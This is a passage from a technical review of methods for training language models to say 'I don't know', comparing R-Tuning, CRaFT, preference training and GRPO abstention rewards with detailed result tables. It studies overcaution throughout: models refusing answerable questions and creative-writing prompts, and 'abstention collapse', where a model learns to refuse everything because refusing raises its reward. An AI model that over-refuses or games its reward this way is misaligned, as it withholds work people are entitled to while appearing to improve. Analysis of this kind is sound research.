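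The finding is convincing, but the mathematical explanation is less so. Zhu and colleagues argue that a small change in the representation can make the probability of the correct answer jump, while the model's overall certainty changes smoothly. But both change smoothly with the representation. A small change can still alter whether the most probable answer is correct, which is enough to explain why right-or-wrong labels differ between neighbouring questions.

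#### Labels that go out of date

The other conflict arises during training, because the developer records what the model knows before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change which facts the model can recall. If the model starts to answer a question correctly halfway through training, the target is still "I don't know", and every further pass over that example trains the model to withhold a correct answer.

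Zhu and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, which they call rehearsal training. They then measured its answers to the rest. On MMLU, the probability of the correct option rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 0.5. This figure overstates how many labels become wrong, because a rise from 0.20 to 0.22 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.9. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12% to 23% of the initially weak questions improved, depending on how many examples the rehearsal used. Stale labels are probably a bigger problem for multiple-choice tests than for recalling rare facts.

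### CRaFT's remedy and its results

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes conflicting examples before the real fine-tuning. It first measures the model's correctness and certainty on every training question. Correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference or, for multiple choice, the probability of the correct option. Certainty is how closely the ten answers agree or, for multiple choice, how concentrated the probability is on one option. CRaFT then runs a rehearsal round of training and measures correctness again.

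Questions below a correctness cutoff become candidates for "I don't know" only if their correctness fell during rehearsal. CRaFT drops those that improved. From the rest, it keeps the correct answers with the highest certainty and the wrong answers with the lowest. This separates the two groups more clearly, but it is most likely to remove the questions that the model gets wrong most consistently, so the model gets few examples of refusing its most confident errors.

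To judge the result, the researchers proposed a Truthful Helpfulness Score. With *T*₀ and *F*₀ as the shares of correct and wrong answers before training, and *T*₁ and *F*₁ afterwards, the score works out to

*T*₁ − *F*₁ × *T*₀/*F*₀.

The second term is the share of correct answers that would be left if someone withheld the untrained model's answers at random until only *F*₁ were wrong. Random withholding therefore scores exactly 0 at any coverage, and a positive score is the number of percentage points by which training beats it. The table shows correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions, with the score in brackets:

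| Model and test | Before training | Correctness labels only | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 (19.7) | 38.5 / 12.9 (23.3) |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 (18.8) | 43.5 / 10.9 (21.5) |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 (11.3) | 43.9 / 36.4 (12.5) |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 (20.4) | 53.3 / 9.6 (34.0) |

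CRaFT scored higher in all four comparisons, so its refusals were better targeted. But Zhu and colleagues presented it as a fix for excessive refusal, and in each case it gave fewer correct answers than the method it was meant to improve. On MMLU, it reduced Llama-3-8B's correct answers by a further 10.6 points and its wrong answers by 12.0 points. That is far better than withholding more answers at random, which would have removed about three correct answers for each wrong one, but the model still refused more often.

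On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, filtering by certainty alone lowered the score from 18.8 to 12.8, while removing stale labels alone raised it to 20.5. Using both filters raised it to 21.5. Zhu and colleagues published these experiments in October 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the conflicts apply to any method that sets its labels before training starts.

### R-Tuning in later experiments

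Newer papers use R-Tuning as a baseline on more recent models. Gao and colleagues used it to fine-tune two models on part of the Natural Questions training set, then tested them on other questions from the same collection. For Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8% and wrong answers from 55.3% to 18.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 23.0% to 9.3% and wrong answers from 44.5% to 3.3%.

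Both models beat random withholding. The trained Llama attempted 43.2% of the questions. Randomly withholding the untrained model's answers to match that coverage would have left 17.8% of questions answered correctly and 25.4% answered wrongly, so training gave 7 points more correct answers and 7 points fewer wrong ones. A perfect selector would have kept all the untrained model's correct answers, which covered 38.7% of questions, and let through only 4.5% wrong. R-Tuning's gain over random withholding was about a third of the gain a perfect selector would have made.

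Qwen was better than Llama at selecting which questions to answer, but it lost three fifths of its original correct answers, compared with just over a third for Llama. It attempted only 12.6% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. Withholding answers at random to reach the same coverage would have left 4.3% of all questions answered correctly and 8.3% answered wrongly. R-Tuning closed about 60% of the gap between that result and perfect selection.

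Comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, with every reference answer left in place, helps to separate the effect of the "I don't know" labels from that of fine-tuning itself. Wei and colleagues also ran both versions, training on CRAG, another set of factual questions. The table shows their CRAG results, for which the model had no documents to consult, alongside those for Natural Questions. Each pair gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions.

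| Model and test | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 40.0 / 60.0 | 24.8 / 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 30.1 / 69.9 | 9.3 / 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 40.1 / 44.5 | 28.9 / 71.1 | 25.8 / 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 30.6 / 48.1 | 24.3 / 75.7 | 14.5 / 21.9 |

The next table shows how many correct answers R-Tuning lost for each wrong answer it removed, compared first with the untrained model and then with ordinary fine-tuning. The figure in brackets is how many would have been lost for each wrong answer removed by withholding answers at random.

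| Model and test | Against the untrained model | Against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.38 (0.70) | 0.37 (0.67) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.33 (0.52) | 0.31 (0.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | 2.86 (0.90) | 0.10 (0.41) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | 0.61 (0.64) | 0.18 (0.32) |

On CRAG, R-Tuning did badly compared with the untrained Llama but well compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Against the untrained Llama, it was much worse than random withholding, losing 14.3 points of correct answers to remove 5.0 points of wrong ones. Against ordinary fine-tuning, it lost only 3.1 points of correct answers and removed 31.6 points of wrong ones. The "I don't know" labels worked, and the problem to fix is the fine-tuning on CRAG's reference answers, which made the model less accurate. Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning on Natural Questions caused no such drop in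 accuracy. For a developer deciding whether to use the method, the comparison with the untrained model is the one that matters.

One possible fix is to replace reference answers with reasoning that the models wrote themselves, which Wei and colleagues also tried. For questions that a model got wrong in all 256 attempts, they chose a response ending in "I don't know", and for the rest they chose one ending in the correct answer. This kept correct answers at 40.4% for Llama and 29.9% for Qwen on CRAG, but wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 48.1% for Llama and fell only from 48.1% to 46.7% for Qwen. The labels were the same as in R-Tuning, so the large difference in results came from the text of the training targets.

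Qwen's R-Tuning results were better on the three question sets outside its training data. Across all four sets, its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%. It therefore lost 0.26 correct answers for each wrong answer removed, compared with 0.37 if answers were withheld at random. An and Xu obtained the best results for R-Tuning when they trained and tested on ParaRel. R-Tuning had a higher reliability score there than their own reinforcement-learning method on both models, but this advantage disappeared on other question sets.

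### Preference training and the [IDK] token

Preference training uses two responses to the same question, one marked as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. A pair can rank "I don't know" above the wrong answer the model tends to give, whereas an ordinary fine-tuning example contains only the target response and can't show the model what to avoid.

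*Rejection Improves Reliability*, the source of the Rely score, applied this idea in a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). Its preferences rank correct answers, abstentions and errors according to how consistently the model answers each question. Gao and colleagues reran the method with DPO. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers fell to 28.7% and its wrong answers to 40.6%. It lost 0.68 correct answers for each wrong one removed, almost the same as the 0.70 expected from withholding answers at random. Qwen2.5-7B did much better. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 24.9%, and its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 31.9%.

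In Wei and colleagues' tests on CRAG, RLKF did better than random withholding on both models. Llama lost 0.68 correct answers for each wrong answer removed, compared with 0.90 for random withholding, and Qwen lost 0.43, compared with 0.64. Both results are better than R-Tuning's against the same untrained models. Qwen also refused fewer questions with RLKF than with R-Tuning on both question sets (43% compared with 87% on Natural Questions), but it was left with many more wrong answers. The tests covered only two models and two question sets, and neither method was consistently better.

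*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng et al., 2024) studied over-abstention after supervised training and also tried preference training. Zhu and colleagues cite the paper for this problem and report that accuracy fell with the supervised method from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a loss of more than a third of the correct answers on each dataset.

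Preference pairs go out of date, as fine-tuning labels do, and Wei and colleagues tested refreshing them. They gave Llama-3.1-8B retrieved documents along with the CRAG questions, trained it with DPO, generated new pairs from the trained model and repeated the process. After three rounds, correct answers had risen from 48.8% to 57.5% and wrong ones had fallen from 43.5% to 29.5%. A single round on fixed pairs had left 43.7% wrong, which supports the idea that stale labels do harm. But a fourth round raised wrong answers to 33.9%, so refreshing the labels isn't enough to keep the training stable.

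Cohen and colleagues (2024), in a paper on explicit modelling of uncertainty, instead added a new token, [IDK], to the model's vocabulary. As An and Xu describe it, the training objective shifts probability towards this token when the model is uncertain about its prediction. Because [IDK] has only one meaning, unlike the common words that make up ordinary refusals, its probability is easy to read as a measure of doubt, and a developer can set a cutoff for it after training.

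### Training on what the model already knows

All of these methods add refusals to the training data. Developers could also remove facts that the model doesn't know. Fine-tuning a model on answers it has never learned teaches it to produce something that looks like a fact, whether or not it knows one. Removing those answers might therefore reduce guessing, even without many examples of "I don't know."

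Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, build such targets from a model's own responses. They split each response into single statements or reasoning steps, use reference information to find the incorrect ones, and either delete them or replace them with "Unsure from Here." A threshold controls how much to cut. The researchers fine-tuned four models on biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, and the average correctness of the statements rose by 15%. With the strictest setting, a version of Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters went from 51% to 87% correct but kept only 53% of the completeness that standard fine-tuning gave. Deleting statements at random would have left correctness at 51%, so the model had learned to leave out statements that were more likely to be wrong. However, this model is far larger than those considered small, and a model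 with less knowledge has fewer correct statements to keep.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a 4-billion-parameter model. They began with 3,468 prompts and human-written responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. In their method, Recall Rewrite, a larger model breaks each response into individual claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3-4B, before any fine-tuning, answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. The larger model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

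The clearest evidence for the approach comes from an experiment in which Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the training data. They made three training sets from the same prompts, with the same 1,777 answered and the same 302 refused. The factual claims kept in the answers were all known, half known or all unknown. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on known claims refused 214 times, the half-and-half model 13 times and the model trained on unknown claims 4 times, although all three had trained on the same 302 refusals. Supported claims made up 52% of the first model's biographies and 39% of each of the other two models' biographies. The experiment did not fully control for length, as the training responses with unknown claims were somewhat shorter.

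This result may partly explain the trouble with labelling rules. If a rule counts a fact as known after one success in 256 attempts, many of the targets will be facts the model can barely recall. Training on them could encourage guessing and work against the "I don't know" examples in the same set, though nobody has tested this directly by varying the number of attempts.

Recall Rewrite made Qwen3-4B more accurate but much less informative. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original responses, it raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but reduced their number from 5,061 to 2,561. The model lost about 0.36 supported claims for each unsupported one removed, whereas deleting claims at random would have lost 0.56. It refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies. A second score, FActScore, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but refusals count as fully supported,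 so a model that refused everything would score 100.

A simpler filter removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability, without asking it any questions. With this filter, Qwen3-4B gave 5,043 supported claims in the biographies, 18 fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning, and about 2,900 fewer unsupported ones. It refused to write about only three people. Recall Rewrite removed more than twice as many unsupported claims, but it also lost far more supported ones.

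Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with an equal number of questions that have no answer. Some rest on false premises (FalseQA), and others ask about invented things (NEC and RefuNQ). Precision is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. Because the two kinds of question are equally common, these figures also determine how many answerable questions the model refused:

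| Test and training | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1% | 56.6% | 12% |
| FalseQA, Recall Rewrite | 74.0% | 64.1% | 23% |
| NEC, ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0% | 43.9% | 12% |
| NEC, Recall Rewrite | 71.4% | 66.3% | 27% |
| RefuNQ, ordinary fine-tuning | 67.7% | 50.7% | 24% |
| RefuNQ, Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 47% |

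Recall improved and precision fell on every test. On FalseQA, the additional refusals involved more answerable questions than unanswerable ones, and accuracy at telling the two apart dropped from 72.6% to 70.8%. On the other two tests, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 3.8 points. The worst-looking result is that the model refused 47% of answerable questions on RefuNQ. This figure is hard to interpret because a 4-billion-parameter model may be unable to answer some of those questions, in which case refusing them would be correct.

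Some of the refusals were clearly mistakes. On an instruction-following test, Recall Rewrite made the model refuse 30 of 541 prompts. Most of these prompts asked for creative writing, which depends little on stored facts. On the remaining prompts, the model did about as well as the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

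## Reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining

Refusal-aware fine-tuning fixes the list of unknown questions before training starts. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this list because it judges an abstention against the results of the model's other attempts at the same question. As the model learns, those results change, and so can the judgment of the abstention.

### How GRPO works

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Each training step goes as follows:

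1. The model generates a group of *G* responses to one question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A grader gives each response *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. A program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

4. The optimizer raises the probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

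Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, pushing it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. There is also a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory. But the model learns nothing from a question when every response gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero.

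### Binary and ternary rewards

A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Wei and colleagues use the example of a group with just one abstention and one wrong answer. Both responses get −1, so the mean is −1 and both advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing about which response was better. A ternary reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The same group then has rewards of 0 and −1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

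When a group of sampled responses includes a correct answer, the binary reward makes abstentions less likely, along with errors. The reward therefore never encourages abstaining and sometimes discourages it, and in Wei and colleagues' training runs abstentions soon almost disappeared.

Godin and colleagues used a three-valued reward in *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) to train a system that answered questions by following links in a database of facts. They found that if "no answer" earned as much as a correct answer, the system learned to give no answer every time.

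A developer can also set the abstention reward to some other value *r*. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and abstaining earns *r*, so answering pays only when

*p* > (1 + *r*)/2.

The developer can also set the answer threshold by changing the reward for abstaining instead of raising the penalty for errors, which stays at −1. A reward of −0.5 gives a threshold of 1/4, 0 gives 1/2 and 0.5 gives 3/4.

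GRPO applies the same rule within each group. If a group contains *c* correct and *w* wrong answers, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when *c*/(*c* + *w*) is below (1 + *r*)/2. For example, if *r* = 0 and a group has one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the advantages are 1.51 for the correct answer, 0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each wrong answer. GRPO therefore reinforces the abstention even though the model answered correctly once. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a correct answer discourages abstaining, but with their reward this is true only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

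### TruthRL's results

TruthRL is Wei and colleagues' name for GRPO with the +1, 0, −1 reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG questions, with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step and to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers against references. The choice of judge matters because a checker that rejects correct answers trains the model not to answer. When the researchers used a simple rule-based checker instead, in a version of the task with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right.

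They tested the models on CRAG and on three sets they had not used in training: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts), and MuSiQue (which requires combining longer chains of facts). The table shows averages over all four sets when the models had no documents to consult. Each pair gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
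|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 53.1 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 | 21.3 / 78.7 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | 9.8 / 11.3 |
| RLKF (preference training) | 24.9 / 34.7 | 16.5 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | 28.6 / 70.6 |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 / 20.5 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

TruthRL removed more than three fifths of Llama's wrong answers with almost no loss of correct ones. The loss was larger for Qwen, whose correct answers fell by 4.1 points while its wrong answers fell by 48.5. That is 0.08 correct answers lost for each wrong one removed, compared with 0.37 for withholding answers at random. R-Tuning left Qwen with slightly fewer wrong answers than TruthRL did, but only about half as many correct ones.

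TruthRL's advantage over random withholding was smallest on MuSiQue, which the averages don't show. The untrained Qwen got 7.9% of MuSiQue questions right and 76.7% wrong. After training, it got 3.6% right and 5.3% wrong. It lost more than half of its correct answers, or 0.06 for each wrong one removed, compared with 0.10 if it had withheld answers at random. A small model asked about rare facts is in the same position, with few correct answers to begin with.

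Training with a binary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.7% and Qwen's from 22.7% to 28.6%, so practice with GRPO improves the answers themselves. Some of TruthRL's correct answers may therefore be new ones that make up for others lost to refusals. A stricter comparison uses the binary-trained models, which had the same practice but no reason to abstain. Against these, Llama lost 0.13 correct answers for each wrong one removed and Qwen lost 0.17, while random withholding would have lost 0.58 and 0.41. The abstentions were still well chosen, but they sacrificed far more correct answers than the comparison with the untrained Llama suggests.

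### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards on Llama-3.1-8B, this time giving it retrieved documents along with the CRAG questions:

| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 0.15 correct answers for each wrong one, and raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed 1.7. The second ratio is about what a threshold of 0.75 should produce, because answers with between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right should include one to three correct answers for each wrong one. A developer who chooses that threshold has decided to give up those answers.

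Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But truthfulness also counts an abstention as 0, so the measure favours the reward that matches it. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2.

Zhang and colleagues found the reward much less useful for controlling how often a model answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B without documents on each of three question sets, using abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0 in separate runs. At −1, where abstaining earns no more than being wrong, the model answered almost everything. The share of questions it answered dropped abruptly at −0.9 and hardly changed as the reward rose to 0, although the threshold in the formula rises from 0.05 to 0.5 between those rewards. They also tested three models of 7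 to 8 billion parameters with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the share answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. In one of those eight, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more. Qwen2.5-7B answered 19.5% of PopQA questions with a reward of −0.5 and 23.2% with a reward of 0.5.

The standard deviation in the advantage formula probably explains much of this. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, rewards of −0.9 and −1 have a mean of −0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The advantages are +1 and −1, as they were with rewards of 0 and −1. When a group contains no correct answer, abstaining therefore gets the same advantage whether its reward is slightly or much higher than an error's. Gao and colleagues found that these groups have the most influence on what a model learns about abstaining, and that early in training they can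 lead it to refuse everything. The size of the reward matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. Groups with a correct answer are more common when the model has documents to read, which may be why Wei and colleagues' three settings produced different refusal rates.

### Evidence that the model learned what it knows

Wei and colleagues argue that TruthRL teaches a model to recognise its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it can and can't answer. Their main evidence comes from CRAG questions that almost none of the methods answered correctly, again with documents available. After TruthRL training, Llama abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% wrongly. Models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with a binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. The TruthRL model abstained on only 24% of CRAG questions overall, so its refusals were concentrated on the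 hard ones.

This is good evidence that the refusals were selective, but it doesn't show how precisely the model can separate what it knows from what it doesn't. Questions that every method fails to answer may share visible features, such as an unusual subject or documents that don't mention the answer. A model could learn to refuse those questions without being able to tell which of two similar towns it has stored a founding year for.

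Another test used comparison questions, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which make a model likely to pick one of the options. Llama's wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mostly because correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so the result provides little evidence about abstaining.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding their list of unknown questions, those that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, to the ternary reward. On these questions, the model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for anything else. This didn't help, and Llama's average truthfulness with documents fell from 25.6 to 23.2 on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers attribute this to the fixed list, which goes out of date just as fine-tuning labels do.

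### Reward sweeps at 2 and 4 billion parameters

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They prompted the models to choose that option unless certain of the answer. They trained the models using GRPO with eight responses per question, about 8,000 training examples and LoRA. LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Each run took about a day.

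The researchers fixed the reward at +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and varied the reward for abstaining. The last column compares each trained model with the untrained model given the same "I don't know" option.

| Model and abstention reward | Answer threshold | Correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Correct lost per wrong removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B, untrained | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | |
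| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | No wrong answers removed |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | No correct answers lost |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 | No wrong answers removed |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | No wrong answers removed |
| 0 | 0.50 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 32 |
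| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 1.02 |

Withholding answers at random would lose 0.92 correct answers for each wrong one it removed with Granite, and 2.40 with Qwen3-4B. Granite trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining and Qwen3-4B trained with a reward of 0.3 both lost fewer.

The test set had only about 100 questions, though, too few to support fine distinctions. The ratio of 32 comes from dividing by a 0.3-point change in wrong answers, which is less than one question. Even the better results are uncertain. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3-4B's risk fell from 29% to 18%, but it attempted only about 58 questions, so the margin of error on the second figure is about 10 points either way. With a reward of 0, Granite's risk fell from 52% to 29%, on about 21 attempted answers. The large changes in how often the models abstained, however, are much too big to be chance.

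Granite went from abstaining on 7% of questions to 78% when the threshold rose from 0.375 to 0.5, and to 100% at 0.65. A model that applied the threshold to each question separately would change more gradually, because it would still answer the questions it was nearly sure of. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it attempted. It mostly answered at thresholds below that figure and mostly abstained at thresholds above it. Qwen3-4B was right on 71% of its attempts, higher than any threshold in the sweep, and it never abstained on most questions. Jha and colleagues credit the larger model with better internal calibration, meaning that it better estimates its chances of being right, but its higher accuracy could explain the same pattern.

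In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error, and varied the size of the penalty. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They predict that, to a first approximation, the model will keep answering if its average success rate is above the threshold set by the penalty and stop answering if it is below. The untrained model solved 70% of the training problems it attempted. With a threshold of about 0.9, both runs ended with the model answering no more than 3% of test problems. An average of 70% normally includes many problems that a model solves almost every time, and the model would have kept answering those if the threshold had applied to each question separately.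 With a threshold of about 0.75, slightly above the starting average, the model kept answering.

They trace this to how updates on one question affect others. On a logic task, they measured how training a 3-billion-parameter model on one problem changed its verdicts on other problems. Before reinforcement learning, an update moved the verdict on nearly all problems by about the same amount, regardless of which verdict was correct. If abstention works similarly, a small model trained with a ternary reward first becomes more likely to say "I don't know" in general, and only later, if at all, learns to distinguish between questions.

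### When the model never tries abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does some of the time. Jha and colleagues encountered this limit when they moved Granite-3.3-2B from multiple choice to Hendrycks MATH, a set of difficult problems with free-form answers. The prompt again told the model to say "I don't know" unless certain, but before training, the model did so in only 0.03% of cases, compared with 6.6% when the phrase was one of five listed options. With eight responses per question, only about one question in 400 would produce an abstention, or about 20 in one pass through 8,000 questions. That is too few for the reward to have much effect. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, though its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%.

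Researchers call this an exploration problem, and *Mem-π* (2026) provides another example. It describes a model that supplies AI agents with relevant past experience and can output an abstain token when it has nothing useful to offer. When initial training gave the token a probability of about 50%, the abstention rate settled within roughly 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When the token's probability started near zero, the abstention rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the other version's rate.

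The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on some examples of "I don't know" first. Jha and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they replaced 30% of the training answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know." In the other, they used R-Tuning labels, which replace the answers to the questions that the model had got wrong. They then ran the same reinforcement learning. The table gives results on the mathematics problems:

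| Training of Granite-3.3-2B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning only (*r* = −0.25) | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 34% |
| Random "I don't know", then reinforcement learning (*r* = −0.5) | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 43% |
| R-Tuning labels, then reinforcement learning (*r* = −0.5) | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 61% |

Both versions solved the exploration problem by making the model abstain often. Jha and colleagues point out that the random version roughly halved the untrained model's wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The comparison with reinforcement learning alone is much less favourable. Randomly withholding 39% of the answers from the model trained that way would have left about 40% of all questions with correct answers and 21% with wrong ones. The model with prior fine-tuning gave fewer correct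 answers and more wrong ones, so its loss of mathematical ability outweighed any gain in knowing when to abstain.

Random labels can teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it, so the model has to learn that entirely through reinforcement learning. Granite didn't learn it on MedMCQA. After training with random labels and a reward of 0 for abstaining, it abstained on 73% of questions and was wrong on 52% of those it answered, the same error rate as before any training.

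R-Tuning labels do contain information about what the model knows, but they gave the worst results in mathematics. Jha and colleagues suggest that the model was already refusing too often after fine-tuning, when about 60% of its responses were "I don't know", and couldn't recover during reinforcement learning. This explanation doesn't fit their MedMCQA results, where the model with R-Tuning labels ended up abstaining on only 4% to 8% of questions, whatever the reward. In mathematics, the reward did control how often the model abstained, from 5% at *r* = −0.95 to 96% at *r* = 0, but this was of little use. At *r* = −0.25, the model answered 19% of the problems and got 54% of those wrong, the same error rate as the untrained model answering every problem.

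Prior fine-tuning may be unnecessary when a model already abstains sometimes. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of answerable questions and questions that lacked information needed to answer them. Before training, the model refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions, often enough for reinforcement learning to work. Reinforcement learning alone raised that to 65.1%, and fine-tuning first raised it only slightly further, to 68.1%. Without fine-tuning, the model also wrongly refused fewer answerable questions, 12.5% compared with 20.4%. But fine-tuning did teach the model to explain its refusals. It correctly identified the missing information in 55.1% of the unanswerable questions with fine-tuning and 8.5% without. A model can recognize such questions from their wording alone, which is easier than recognizing that it has never learned a particular fact,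 such as a date.

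## Why training can end in refusing everything

Suppose a small model answers every question in its training set and gets 30% right. With the ternary reward, it earns an average of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 per question. If it learns to refuse everything, the average rises to 0. A developer who watches only the reward sees a curve that climbs and levels off, much as it would in successful training, while coverage falls to zero. This failure is called abstention collapse. Once it is complete, GRPO can't undo it, because every response earns the same reward and every advantage is zero.

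Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with the ternary reward, using batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. The share of correct answers dropped early in every run, and with a batch size of 64 the model soon abstained on every question.

### The groups that teach a model to abstain

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and sorted each group of eight by the kinds of responses it contained. Among the groups that affect what a model learns about abstaining, the most common kind had wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer.

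Take a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantage of the abstention is

(0 + 0.875) / 0.331 = 2.65,

while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. As in the earlier example with two responses, lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't change these advantages as long as it stays above −1.

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the push towards abstaining also reinforces itself. If *k* of the eight responses abstain and the rest are wrong, the abstentions' advantages add up to √(*k*(8 − *k*)). This total rises from 2.65 for one abstention to 4 for four, then falls back to 2.65 for seven, but it never turns negative. Only correct answers could reverse the push, and these become rarer as the model makes fewer attempts. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, the chance of at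 least one correct answer is 83% in eight attempts but only 36% in two.

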